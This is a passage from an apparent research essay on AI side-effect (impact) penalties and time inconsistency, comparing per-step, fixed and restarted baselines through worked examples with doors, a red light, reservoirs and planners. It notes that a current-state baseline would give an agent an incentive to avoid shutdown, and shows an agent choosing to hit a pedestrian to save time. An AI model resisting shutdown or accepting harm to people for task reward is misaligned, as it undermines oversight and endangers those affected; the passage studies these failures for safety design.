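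Besides making an exception for inaction, the theorem assumes that the unit stays constant. In Turner's design, the agent re-estimates the unit at every step and uses the smallest non-zero value so far, so the unit can fall but never rise. Suppose a task is worth 0.6 and takes two actions, each with an unscaled penalty of 0.1. With N = 1 and a unit of 0.5, each action has a scaled penalty of 0.2, so the plan scores 0.2 and the agent begins. If the unit then falls to 0.125, the second action's penalty rises to 0.8, which is more than the task is worth, and the agent stops halfway. If the agent could have foreseen the fall but scored the whole plan using the old unit, this is a real failure of the plan test.

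The forecasts must also all end on the same date. Turner arranges this by dividing time into long epochs, of 100 years for example, and having every plan run to the end of the current one. If the end date kept moving forward, the penalty for the same future action could change each time the agent replanned. The agent clears its ledger at the end of each epoch, but this doesn't overturn any plan because none extends beyond that point.

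The version that Turner and colleagues published a year later avoids the problem with the unit. It divides each penalty by a quantity calculated in the state where the agent takes the action, so the agent can allow for any foreseeable change in scale. It keeps no record of past penalties, so the agent's valuation of its plan drifts, but the ranking of plans stays the same because the penalty for each remaining action doesn't change. A restarted penalty measures the whole remaining plan afresh from the present, so the ranking may change.

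### The door left open

On the trip to the store, the agent earns 10 once it has walked away from the house. Opening or closing the door incurs a penalty of 3, and closing it also takes an effort of 1. There is no discounting.

If the agent leaves the door open, it gets 10 − 3 = 7. If it closes the door, it gets 10 − 3 − 3 − 1 = 3, so it plans from the start to leave the door open. On the doorstep, it has already incurred the penalty for opening the door, so leaving it open is worth 10 and closing it is worth 6. The difference is still 4, so the agent leaves the door open as planned.

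The bottom row of this table shows that case. The other two rows show what would happen if the penalty treated the sign of the change differently.

| Penalty | Indoors: leave open | Indoors: close | Doorstep: leave open | Doorstep: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Losses only | 7 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Absolute | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

In every row, the agent prefers the same plan on the doorstep as it did indoors, by the same margin. All three penalties are therefore time-consistent, but only the signed one leads the agent to close the door. The other two produce lock-in. Even when closing the door carries no penalty, as in the middle row, the agent gains nothing by closing it, so it avoids the effort.

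Inaction rollouts also penalise the agent for the effects of the wind, but they don't make it close the door. Suppose the forecast from an open door includes a broken vase, which raises the penalty for opening the door from 3 to 8. With absolute differences, closing the door adds another penalty of 8 because it changes the forecast back. Leaving the door open is now worth 10 − 8 = 2 and closing it is worth 10 − 8 − 8 − 1 = −7. The gap has grown from 4 to 9, so the greater the harm in the forecast, the larger the penalty for preventing it. If the penalty for opening the door were 11, the agent would stay at home, even though it could go out and close the door behind it without breaking anything.

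Vika's red-light example has the same structure with higher stakes. An agent earns a reward for driving along a straight road from A to B. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed, so doing nothing will take it through a red light and into a pedestrian crossing the road. The rollout predicts the collision when the agent accelerates, so the agent is penalised for it then, whether or not it later stops. When it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome. Driving on adds no further penalty, while braking doesn't reverse the earlier one and probably adds another.

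Suppose reaching B is worth 20 points, the predicted collision incurs a penalty of 8, and stopping at the light loses 1 point through delay. If the penalty counts only losses, the agent's total is 12 if it drives on and 11 if it brakes. At the light, the agent has already been penalised, so the values of driving on and braking are now 20 and 19. Driving on is better by one point both times, so the agent plans to hit the pedestrian to save time and carries out the plan.

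Raising the penalty for the collision doesn't make the agent brake. At a penalty of 15, driving on is worth 5 and braking is worth 4, and above 20 the agent never sets off. Stuart Armstrong and Krakovna discussed the example in the comments on her post. Armstrong thought it showed that a penalty has to take meaning into account, since it is bad if a pedestrian dies but fine if a pigeon on the road flies away. Krakovna replied that the distance measure can already assign a larger penalty to the pedestrian's death, and that the example instead shows that the agent has no reason to undo a delayed effect of either kind. The arithmetic supports Krakovna, because the agent incurs the collision penalty on both plans, so the size of that penalty can't influence the choice between them.

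The stepwise baseline is attractive because its penalty gives the agent no reason to offset its earlier actions, for example by putting a rescued vase back on the belt. Vika traces the problem to this same feature. Braking at the light offsets the earlier acceleration, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake either.

### Per-action comparisons in recent work

Researchers still compare actions with inaction, but they define "inaction" in different ways. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, for example, compares an agent's results with what would happen if nobody deployed it, rather than making a separate comparison for each action. This reference point stays the same whatever the agent does.

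By contrast, the penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* compares each action with doing nothing in the same state, across a set of random goals, and counts only losses. A second term measures how the action changes another individual's prospects, and it counts both gains and losses. The agent is therefore rewarded for improving another individual's position but not for repairing the environment. In one test, a person is trapped in a vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it. The rescue rate was 0.3% with the penalty alone and 99.8% with both terms. In a similar test with nobody trapped, the agent with both terms left 99.2% of the vats intact. Both terms depend only on the current state and action, so the consistency proof applies once the agent has learned the terms' values.

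*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent with five objectives, weighted so that those higher on the list take precedence. The fourth is a version of the attainable utility penalty, applied in every round. Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the agent's estimate of the current state. This baseline matches the stepwise one only where nothing changes by itself. At the sushi restaurant, the agent would be penalised when the diner ate.

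Turner pointed out another problem with this baseline in a comment on Vika's post. A running agent that lets itself be shut down loses almost everything it could have achieved, so a comparison with the current state gives it a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. Nayebi's design counters this by ranking deference to humans and access to the off-switch above the impact penalty. As for time consistency, the penalty depends on what the agent believes before and after each action. If we treat those beliefs as part of the state, the penalty is again an ordinary reward.

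In Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the comparison is with a baseline action that the designer chooses for each state. It could be doing nothing, deferring to someone else, or whichever action does the least known harm. Several overseers, which may be smaller AI models, score both the proposed action and the baseline action, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. The weight on this penalty changes during use, according to the rule

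λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm observed after the last action, from 0 to 1, α is the level of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, an action that causes the maximum harm raises the weight by 0.95, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. The same action in the same state can therefore cost more on one occasion than on another. The rule compares only the actions available at the moment, so it contains no long-term plan that a new weight could overturn. An agent that did plan ahead under such a penalty would have to include the weight in its description of the state, and predict how its own actions would change it.

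Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies a similar idea to insurance. Before an AI agent takes an action with outside consequences, the system calculates how much more risk the action carries than a safe default. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed change without making it. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the operator can't pick whichever one makes the action look least risky. The agent starts with a risk budget, and each action uses some of it. If the budget can't cover an action, the system blocks it, substitutes the default or asks a human.

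The "time-consistent" in Chen's title refers to how the system measures risk. If one prospect is certain to look no riskier than another at some later date, the measure must rank them that way today. Chen notes that some common measures can fail this requirement, including one based on the average loss in the worst cases. The theorem doesn't cover the agent's own plans, although an agent that knows its remaining budget can take it into account from the start.

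Chen also proves that when the charge depends only on the agent's total exposure to risk, splitting one large transfer into ten small ones doesn't change the total charge, because the charges for a series of actions cancel in the same way as signed differences. The agent can't use this to earn a refund, since each action in Chen's model can only add to the total exposure. In the general version, an action that reduces risk incurs no charge but doesn't replenish the budget, so repairing damage gives the agent no more room to act.

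## Penalties that restart from the present at every replanning

Some plans have little impact overall but begin with a high-impact step, and an agent penalised for each step has to act in convoluted ways to carry them out. For example, it is penalised for opening the front door even if it then closes the door behind it and so changes almost nothing. Turner listed this problem among the open questions in the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* and thanked a user called cousin_it for raising it.

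An obvious remedy is to penalise the plan instead of the action. The agent forecasts how the world will end up if it follows the whole plan and how it will end up if it does nothing from now on, and is penalised for the difference. This works well if the agent plans only once. But if it replans at every step and restarts the comparison from its current state each time, it has a *restarted penalty*, and it can change its plan without learning anything new.

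### The term that changes

Let T be a fixed final time. Write s_T(p) for the state at T if the agent follows plan p, and Iₜ for the state at T if the agent does nothing from time t onward. D measures how far apart two final states are, and β is the price of a unit of difference, as before. With no discounting, the agent at time t picks the plan that maximises

Jₜ(p) = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T − β · D(s_T(p); Iₜ)

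and one step later it picks the plan that maximises

Jₜ₊₁(p) = rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T − β · D(s_T(p); Iₜ₊₁)

The second line omits the reward rₜ, but this doesn't affect the ranking because all the plans still open at t + 1 began with the same action and earned the same rₜ. Each plan's final state is also unchanged. The ranking can therefore change only because Iₜ₊₁ has replaced Iₜ, so the agent now compares its plan with a forecast made after its latest action instead of before it.

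In a world without chance, Iₜ₊₁ is the same as Iₜ whenever the agent does nothing at time t, because the forecast assumed it would do nothing. The baseline therefore moves only when the agent acts. This means that an agent with a restarted penalty changes its mind because of something it did, unlike the worker who puts off his April job because a date has arrived.

*Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, 2016) considers payoffs F(x, X_T), where X_T is the final state and x is the state from which the agent judges its plan. The paper points out that Bellman's principle fails once x appears in the payoff. The restarted penalty belongs to this class because the state at time t determines the forecast Iₜ.

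Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, stress that when the agent judges again from a new state, its criterion changes even if its behaviour stays the same. They derive an equation that can replace Bellman's when an agent foresees its own replanning. Its extra terms account for the change in value that comes only from updating x, and they vanish if the payoff does not depend on x. They also show that discounting that favours the present is a special case, in which time takes the place of x. The worker and the agent on the doorstep therefore have the same kind of problem, although the passage of time alone is enough to cause the worker's.

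### Judging the door twice

As before, reaching the store earns 10, closing the door takes an effort of 1, and a difference in the door's position carries a penalty of 3. The doorstep column leaves out the 10 because the agent will earn it whether or not it closes the door.

| Plan | Indoors | On the doorstep |
|---|---|---|
| Close the door | 10 − 1 − 0 = 9 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Leave it open | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 |

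While the agent is indoors, it predicts that the door will stay closed if it does nothing. A plan that ends with the door closed matches that prediction and carries no penalty, so the agent sets out intending to close the door behind it. Once the agent is on the doorstep with the door open, it predicts that the door will stay open if it does nothing, so closing it now counts as a change and leaving it open does not.

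Indoors, the agent preferred closing the door by 2 points, but on the doorstep it prefers leaving it open by 4. It learned nothing on the way, and it could have correctly worked out indoors what it would forecast from the doorstep. This is therefore a true preference reversal, and the agent fails the plan test.

When the agent first plans, the restarted penalty uses the initial inaction baseline that Krakovna and colleagues recommended, so it gives the right answer indoors. It goes wrong only when the agent replans.

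If we add the 10 back to the doorstep column, leaving the door open is worth 10 and closing it is worth 6, the same values as under an absolute per-step penalty. On the doorstep, both agents therefore walk away and let the wind in, but their intentions indoors were different. The agent with the per-step penalty valued closing the door at 3 and never meant to do it, whereas the agent with the restarted penalty valued it at 9 and did mean to.

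More generally, suppose the agent incurs a penalty of δ if the door's state differs from the baseline, and closing the door takes an effort of e. Closing is better by δ − e indoors and worse by δ + e on the doorstep, so the agent reverses its preference whenever δ is greater than e. A heavier penalty doesn't prevent the reversal. If leaving the door open also leads to a broken vase, and δ rises to 8, closing is better by 7 indoors and worse by 9 on the doorstep.

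Penalising only losses doesn't prevent the reversal either. Once the agent is on the doorstep, closing the door would carry no penalty, but it would still take an effort of 1 and gain the agent nothing, so it would be worth −1, compared with 0 for leaving the door open. Signed differences remove the reversal because closing the door then earns a credit of 3, for a total of 2 after the effort, and the agent carries out its plan.

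The restarted penalty can also lead to harm that a per-step penalty would have prevented. Suppose δ is 11. The agent with the per-step penalty stays at home, because the penalty for opening the door exceeds the value of the trip. The agent with the restarted penalty still values the trip at 9, since it expects to close the door behind it. It goes out, replans, and leaves the door open. By the standard it used indoors, the outcome is worth 10 − 11 = −1, which is worse than staying at home.

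### When the ranking survives

The reversal isn't inevitable. When Iₜ₊₁ replaces Iₜ, the penalty on each plan may change, and if it changes by the same amount for every plan that began with the same action, the ranking stays as it was. So the condition is that

D(s_T(p); Iₜ) − D(s_T(p); Iₜ₊₁)

is the same for every such plan p. One plan tells us what the amount has to be. If the agent takes its first action and then stops, it ends up in Iₜ₊₁, so the term on the right is zero and the difference is D(Iₜ₊₁; Iₜ). Every other plan must therefore satisfy

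D(s_T(p); Iₜ) = D(Iₜ₊₁; Iₜ) + D(s_T(p); Iₜ₊₁)

The penalty on the whole path must equal the penalty already incurred plus the penalty that the next self computes. If a plan violates this equation, then for some rewards the agent will change its mind about whether to continue with that plan or stop. For other rewards, its ranking may stay the same if one plan is far enough ahead.

We can test the condition with an agent that controls a single number, which changes only when the agent changes it. After each change, the baseline is therefore the number's current value.

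| Path | Measure | Whole path | Already incurred + next self | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 2 → 5 | Absolute distance | 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Holds |
| 0 → 2 → 0 | Absolute distance | 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Fails |
| 0 → 2 → 5 | Squared distance | 25 | 4 + 9 = 13 | Fails |

With absolute distance, the condition holds as long as every plan the agent considers keeps moving in the same direction. The penalties for the separate moves then add up to the penalty for the whole path, and the restarted penalty ranks the plans exactly as a per-step penalty would. The condition fails when a plan doubles back. The door is such a round trip, with a penalty of 0 for the whole path and 3 + 3 = 6 for the separate moves.

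If the penalty measure obeys the triangle inequality, the penalty for a whole plan never exceeds the sum of the penalties for its steps. Any error in the agent's planning is therefore an underestimate of the penalty for the rest of the plan. Once the agent has begun and discovers the larger penalty, it may give up on something it meant to do, such as closing the door.

Squared distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality, and in the last row of the table the penalty for the whole journey exceeds the sum of the penalties for its parts. The rest of the journey therefore carries a smaller penalty once the agent is under way, so the agent may go further than it planned. Suppose an agent that manages a reservoir earns 10 for each centimetre of water it releases, and its penalty is the square of the change in level. Releasing x centimetres scores 10x − x². The best choice is to release 5 centimetres,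 which scores 25, while releasing 10 scores 0. The agent plans to release 5 and stop.

Once the agent has released 5 centimetres, the lower level becomes the baseline, and releasing another 5 centimetres scores 25 again. After ten rounds the level has dropped by half a metre. The agent has earned 500 before penalties, while a penalty measured from the original level would be 2,500. A squared per-step penalty would lead to the same result, but the agent would have planned it from the start, like the firm that spreads its purchases of machines over several years, whereas under the restarted penalty it expects each release to be the last.

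Björk and colleagues analyse a standard control problem with this kind of squared penalty. A controller wants the system to finish close to where it is now, without spending much energy on steering. They trace the inconsistency to the target, which moves with the system. If random noise pushes the system from 0 to 2, the controller's earlier self wants it brought back towards 0, while its later self wants it to finish at 2.

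Reversibility also breaks the condition, because its penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after the first irreversible act. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 for each of two shortcuts and breaks a vase on each. It would score 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 by taking both, 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 by taking one, and 0 by taking neither, so it plans to take both. After the first shortcut, the baseline includes the broken vase, and breaking the second would be a new irreversible change. The second shortcut now scores −0.4, so the robot stops, having carried out the option it had ranked last. A per-step penalty would have been 1 for each vase, and the robot would have left both alone.

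Signed differences always satisfy the condition. If V is the quantity that the designer wants to preserve, then

V(Iₜ) − V(s_T) = [V(Iₜ) − V(Iₜ₊₁)] + [V(Iₜ₊₁) − V(s_T)]

whatever route the agent takes. The price of this consistency is the offsetting that Turner wanted to rule out.

### Turner's remark and the button

Turner noted the problem briefly in 2018. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he asks whether the penalty should depend on how finely the designer divides behaviour into actions, as it does with absolute differences. He mentions that the agent could instead "do the whole plan and penalize the difference", but adds that such versions are not dynamically consistent. The post doesn't prove this or give an example, but the door is one.

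The same post describes an agent that forgets its past penalties. Pressing a button carries a penalty of 0.1, and the agent expects a gain of 0.5. Five presses would cancel that gain, so the agent never plans more than five. But if it presses the button and gets nothing, the 0.1 it has already incurred no longer counts when it plans again, and another press still has an expected gain of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1. If the presses keep failing, the agent can continue indefinitely, or at least until the failures convince it that the button doesn't work. After twenty presses it has had an impact of 2, although the task can never be worth more than 1.

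This resembles the door, but I would not call it a reversal of the same kind.

The baseline doesn't affect this, and each press carries the same penalty whenever the agent evaluates it. If a plan can include responses to bad luck, "keep pressing until it works" was already attractive at the start, because each further press gains 0.4 on average. The agent can exceed its limit of five presses without turning against its plan, because the count restarts at every replanning.

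Turner's ledger restores the limit. After n failed presses, the agent subtracts the penalties for all of them from any plan that involves acting, so another press is worth

0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1n

Doing nothing is worth 0, because the ledger exempts inaction from past penalties. After four failures the two options tie, and after five another press is worth −0.1, so the agent stops. Without the exemption, the agent would subtract 0.1n from both options and go on pressing.

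However, the ledger can't fix the inconsistency in the door example. If the agent still counts the penalty of 3 for opening the door once it reaches the doorstep, leaving the door open is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and closing it is worth 10 − 1 − 3 − 3 = 3. The agent subtracts the same earlier penalty from both plans, so it still leaves the door open. Turner's proof of consistency doesn't apply, because it covers only an agent that adds up a separate penalty for each action when it first makes its plan. To keep to its plan, the agent with the restarted penalty would have to remember that its original baseline was a closed door, but the ledger records only how much penalty it has incurred.

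### Whether anyone would build this

One could fairly object that nobody would give an agent such an objective. The main published penalties apply to each action separately, and Turner dismissed the whole-plan version in half a sentence. A designer who compared Jₜ with Jₜ₊₁ would notice the problem immediately.

But a designer can end up with a restarted penalty without ever writing it down. Many robots already plan in a way that invites it. In model predictive control, a standard engineering method, the controller works out a sequence of actions, carries out the first, looks at where it has ended up, and works out a new sequence. Suppose an engineer adds a side-effect check that compares the outcome of the current sequence with the outcome of stopping now. Every part of this design is reasonable, and the result is a restarted penalty. An agent built on a language model would have one too,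 if its instructions told it to weigh each new plan against taking no further action. (Such planners often move the final date forward as well, which causes a separate problem.)

Some proposals in the literature come close to this kind of penalty. For example, Lindner and colleagues suggest that the forecast should follow the agent's current policy. If the designer applies that forecast once to each plan and compares it with inaction from the present, the penalty restarts whenever the agent replans.

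Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent could choose a whole policy for the next τ steps, and observe that this amounts to an initial inaction baseline that begins at the moment of choice. Within that window the agent has a reason to offset its effects, which they welcome because a robot that opens the door to fetch groceries ought to close it. They are warier of offsetting over long periods, because other people may have made decisions that rely on an old change, and reversing it could severely harm them. This is a good reason to let the baseline move eventually.

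The robot closes the door if it carries out its policy to the end of the window, but not if it replans on the doorstep. Something unrelated to the door can cause it to replan. Suppose the robot steps outside, finds a bicycle lying across the path and works out a new route. It has a good reason to change the route, but the new plan also comes with a new forecast of what would happen if the robot did nothing. The door is open in that forecast, so the robot no longer plans to close it. A designer who tested the robot only on clear paths might never see this happen.

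An objective can also restart without anyone designing it to. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo give the example of a government that dislikes raising taxes or cutting spending, but wants the national debt to finish close to the level it inherited. If the debt drifts upwards during its term, the next government inherits the higher level and aims for that instead. They call this the "drifting goalpost". Their baseline is the present debt, rather than a forecast of what the debt would become if the government did nothing, but it resets in the same way. In their calculations, a government that foresees the resets achieves a lower expected cost, measured by the first day's objective, than one that expects its successors to keep to its plan. The gap widens as the penalty for missing the target grows.

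## Naive and sophisticated planners compared

If a government can reduce its losses by foreseeing that its target will shift, an AI agent whose penalty baseline restarts at every step might also gain by predicting how its own preferences will change. In some problems this foresight prevents the whole loss, in others it changes nothing, and in a few it leaves the agent worse off. This section compares planners by scoring every outcome as the agent at the start, called the first self, would score it.

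### A trip worth less

When reaching the store earned 10, the trip was worthwhile even if the door stayed open. Suppose it earns only 2, while closing the door still takes an effort of 1 and a difference in the door's position still carries a penalty of 3. Staying at home is worth 0. From indoors, going out and closing the door is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and leaving it open is worth 2 − 3 = −1.

The committed planner goes out, closes the door and gets 1.

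The naive planner starts with the same plan but, as before, abandons it at the door, because leaving the door open is now worth 2 and closing it is worth 2 − 1 − 3 = −2. The first self scores the open door as −1, which is worse than never moving.

The sophisticated planner predicts what it will do on the doorstep before it opens the door. It can't count on closing the door behind it, so it compares −1 for going out with 0 for staying at home, and stays at home. It avoids the naive planner's loss but doesn't earn the one point that the committed planner gets.

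If the trip earns R, the committed planner goes out whenever R is above 1 and gets R − 1. The naive planner goes out under the same condition but gets only R − 3. The sophisticated planner goes out only when R is above 3, and also gets R − 3. Foresight therefore makes a difference only when R is between 1 and 3. At the original reward of 10, the sophisticated planner correctly predicts that it will leave the door open, but still goes out.

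Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example with the same structure. The first self values three courses of action at 9, 8 and 5. It can take the 8 immediately. If it waits for the 9, the next self, which weights the rewards differently, will choose the course that the first self values at 5. The sophisticated agent therefore takes the 8.

### A walk that starts again at every step

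In the door example, the agent abandons something it meant to do. A penalty that restarts at every step can also lead the agent to do too much, as in the reservoir example. Foresight works better in this second kind of case.

An agent stands on square 0 of a long row and has six steps. At each step it either stands still or moves one square forward. It earns 4 for every square it has advanced by the end, and its penalty is the square of the distance between its final square and the baseline. Nothing moves unless the agent does, so the baseline is the square it is standing on when it plans. From square x, a plan that ends on square y is worth

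4y − (y − x)²

If the agent intends to advance k more squares, this equals 4x + (4k − k²). The 4x term is the same for every plan, so only 4k − k² affects the choice.

| Further squares, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k − k² | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 | −12 |

The first self wants to advance two squares, which is worth 4. The committed planner does this and then stands still.

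The naive planner also intends to advance two squares and then stop, and it moves to square 1. When it plans again from there, advancing two more squares is again the best choice, so it aims for square 3. From square 2 it aims for square 4. This continues until the last step, when it has time for only one more square and takes it. It finishes on square 6, which the first self values at 24 − 36 = −12.

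This result depends on the assumption that the agent moves early when it is indifferent. The formula gives the same value to every schedule that places its two moves among the six steps. A naive agent that always moved as late as possible would stand still for four steps, move twice, and finish on square 2 by luck. Even a slight preference for moving sooner would prevent this.

Each replanning shifts the baseline by only one square, but together the shifts turn a value of 4 into −12. Lattimore and Hutter prove a similar result for agents whose discounting changes with age. The naive planner's loss, measured by its initial standard, is limited by the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next, and in the worst case it comes close to that limit. They conclude that rounding errors in an otherwise consistent discount function do little harm. The theorem offers less assurance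 for an agent whose weights keep changing by small amounts, because the changes add up.

The sophisticated planner solves the walk by *backward induction*. It first works out what it would do at the last step, then uses that answer to work out the step before, and so on back to the start. It can ignore which square it will be on, because only the number of further squares affects each choice.

| Steps left | Squares it will advance later | If it moves now | If it stands still | Choice |
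|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 square in all, worth 3 | 0 squares, worth 0 | Move |
| 2 | 1 | 2 squares, worth 4 | 1 square, worth 3 | Move |
| 3 | 2 | 3 squares, worth 3 | 2 squares, worth 4 | Stand still |
| 4 | 2 | 3 squares, worth 3 | 2 squares, worth 4 | Stand still |
| 5 | 2 | 3 squares, worth 3 | 2 squares, worth 4 | Stand still |
| 6 | 2 | 3 squares, worth 3 | 2 squares, worth 4 | Stand still |

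The agent waits for four steps and then moves twice. It finishes on square 2 with a value of 4, where the committed planner also finishes, although it has no way to bind itself. No row contains a tie, so the result doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule.

The agent waits because its later selves would go too far if they had the time. It would like to move at once and then stop, but it knows that it would still move at the last two steps, for a total of three squares. With 100 steps available, it would stand still for the first 98. Waiting doesn't make the agent worse off in this problem because only the final square counts, but it would if arriving sooner brought the reward sooner.

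Using up the available time doesn't help in the door example, because a deadline can't make an agent finish something it no longer wants to do. It can only stop the agent from doing more than it intended.

### The outcomes side by side

With a fixed baseline, every type of planner reaches the same answer in each problem. The world would stay as it is if the agent did nothing, so the starting-state and initial inaction baselines are the same, with the door closed and the agent on square 0. On the doorstep, closing the door is still worth 1 and leaving it open is still worth −1. On square 2, stopping is still the best choice. The agent never comes to prefer a different action from the one it planned, so a naive planner does as well as a committed one.

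Under the per-step penalty, opening the door incurs a penalty of 3 whatever happens next. That exceeds the reward of 2, so the agent stays at home. In the walk, each move takes the agent one square away from where it would otherwise have been, which incurs a penalty of 1² = 1. Each move also earns 4, for a net gain of 3, so the agent walks all six squares.

The values below are the first self's, as calculated with the restarted penalty at the start.

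| Penalty and planner | Door, reward 2 | Value | Walk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted, committed | Goes out, closes the door | 1 | Moves 2 squares, then stops | 4 |
| Restarted, naive | Goes out, leaves the door open | −1 | Moves 6 squares | −12 |
| Restarted, sophisticated | Stays at home | 0 | Waits 4 steps, then moves 2 squares | 4 |
| Fixed baseline, any planner | Goes out, closes the door | 1 | Moves 2 squares, then stops | 4 |
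| Per-step, any planner | Stays at home | 0 | Moves 6 squares | −12 |

Two of the agents in the table walk six squares, but as with the reservoir, only the one with the per-step penalty planned to go that far. It values the walk at 24 − 6 = 18 and prefers it to stopping at square 2. Because the two agents move identically, an observer who saw an agent drift steadily away from its starting point couldn't conclude that it was time-inconsistent. To find out, the observer would have to ask it for its plan at the start.

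Staying at home is just as ambiguous. The agent with the per-step penalty stays because the penalty for opening the door is too large, whatever it does afterwards, whereas the sophisticated agent would go out if it could be sure of closing the door.

### Equilibrium between successive selves

The sophisticated planner's solution is an *equilibrium* of a game in which each self makes one move. Let π be a policy, and let Jₜ(s; π) be the value that the agent at step t, in state s, puts on following π from then on. The policy is an equilibrium if

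Jₜ(s; π) ≥ Jₜ(s; a at step t, then π)

for every step t, state s and action a. No self can do better by changing its own action while the later selves keep to the policy. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium. It has to hold even in states that the agent will never reach, because the first self's reason for standing still on square 0 depends on what the agent would do if it moved to square 1.

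Walking at every step fails this test because, if the five later selves are sure to walk, the first self does better by standing still. The agent then ends on square 5 instead of square 6, for a value of −5 instead of −12.

If there is a final step and a finite number of actions, backward induction always finds an equilibrium. Lesmana and Pun use it for a general class of objectives in which the value of a final state may depend on the state from which the agent evaluates it. The restarted penalty has this form.

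Backward induction can't start without a final step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the influence of rewards approaches zero as they move further into the future. They solve versions of the problem with later and later end dates by backward induction, then show that some of these solutions approach a limit that is itself an equilibrium. Their agents change the weights they give to different dates, not their baselines, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover a restarted penalty with no final date.

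In continuous time, a self that controls a single instant has almost no effect on anything. Researchers therefore let it deviate for a short period and take the limit as the period shrinks to zero. One definition of a sophisticated plan requires only that the gain from deviating, per unit of time, be no more than zero in the limit. A stronger definition requires that no sufficiently short deviation bring any gain at all. *Variance strikes back* (2025), a paper on games between several time-inconsistent players, notes that plans of the stronger kind can fail to exist and cites a mean-variance investment problem. Whether a sophisticated plan exists may therefore depend on the definition used.

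There can also be more than one equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a prize once, and the prize grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Each self does better to wait if the next self will collect the larger prize, and to collect now if the next self will wait, because it doesn't care about anything after that. Selves that collect must therefore alternate with selves that wait, which leaves two equilibria. In one the agent collects 1/2 at once, and in the other it collects 2/3 a step later. The first self prefers the second equilibrium and, because it moves first, could choose it. But Lattimore and Hutter find the general question of how selves would settle on an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied", and see it as another reason to give an agent consistent preferences.

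A restarted penalty can have the same problem even with a deadline. Suppose the penalty at the door counts only losses and closing the door takes no effort. The agent is then indifferent on the doorstep between closing the door and leaving it open. But when it is still indoors, the choice matters to it, because the trip is worth 2 if it will close the door and −1 if it won't. Going out and closing the door is an equilibrium, and so is staying at home because it expects that it would leave the door open.

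Ties like this are harmless for a time-consistent agent, since every self agrees that the tied plans are equally good. For this agent, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule in the planning software determines whether it ever leaves the house. A designer could make the agent break ties in favour of its earlier plan, but that helps only with exact ties. If closing the door takes any effort, the doorstep self strictly prefers to leave it open.

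### When foresight makes things worse

At the door, a sophisticated planner never does worse than a naive one by the first self's standard. This is because there is only one later decision, which both planners make in the same way, and the sophisticated planner foresees it and picks the best response. With two or more later decisions, this result is no longer guaranteed, because foresight also changes what the later selves do.

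Suppose an agent has three steps to replace stale water in a tank. At each step it can drain 4 centimetres, add 2 centimetres of fresh water, or wait. Each addition earns 5, draining earns nothing, and the restarted penalty is the square of the change in the water level. As in the walk, the agent acts early when it is indifferent.

At the start, the best plan is to drain the tank and refill it completely. This earns 10 with no penalty, since the level ends where it began. But once the tank is low, the low level is the baseline. Adding water twice is then worth 10 − 16 = −6, and adding it once is worth 5 − 4 = 1.

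The naive planner therefore decides to add water once, and does so immediately. At the last step it plans again from the new level. One more addition is again worth 5 − 4 = 1, so it tops up the tank. By changing its mind twice, it has carried out the original plan in full, and the first self's value is 10.

At the second step, the sophisticated planner knows that it will add water at the third step whatever it does now. Adding water now would lead to a full tank, worth −6 by its current standard, so it waits. It adds water only at the third step and leaves the tank 2 centimetres short. The first self values this outcome at 5 − 4 = 1. It foresees the outcome and still drains the tank, because no other first move leads to a better one.

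The first self values the sophisticated planner's result 9 points lower than the naive planner's. The second self prefers the sophisticated planner's result, which it values at 1, to the naive planner's, which it values at −6.

Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, presents a harder case, in which every self would have been better off under a different plan. The agent controls a quantity between −1 and 1 over a period divided into shorter and shorter intervals. The only equilibrium is to keep the quantity at 0 throughout, which has a cost of 0. Another plan sets it to 1 for the first three quarters of each interval and −1 for the last quarter. The cost of this plan is −1/32 at the start and stays negative until the end, so every self prefers it to the equilibrium.

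Zhang compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners both do badly because neither can trust the other. Successive selves belong to the same agent, and Zhang sees no reason for them to play as if they were rivals. I find this only partly convincing. The better plan is not an equilibrium, so at some moment a self that follows it must pass up something it prefers. It has to trust later selves to do the same, and those selves can't reward it, because by then it is in the past.

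The example needs continuous time, because in a problem with discrete steps the last self always gets what it wants in equilibrium. Zhang notes that all the earlier selves could still prefer a different plan.

Time inconsistency can also harm naive planners. In Zhang's second example, an agent always wants to do nothing now and progressively more later, so it never does anything. A steadily declining level of effort would have given a loss one-sixth lower, as judged by the agent at every moment.

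### Training a naive planner into a sophisticated one

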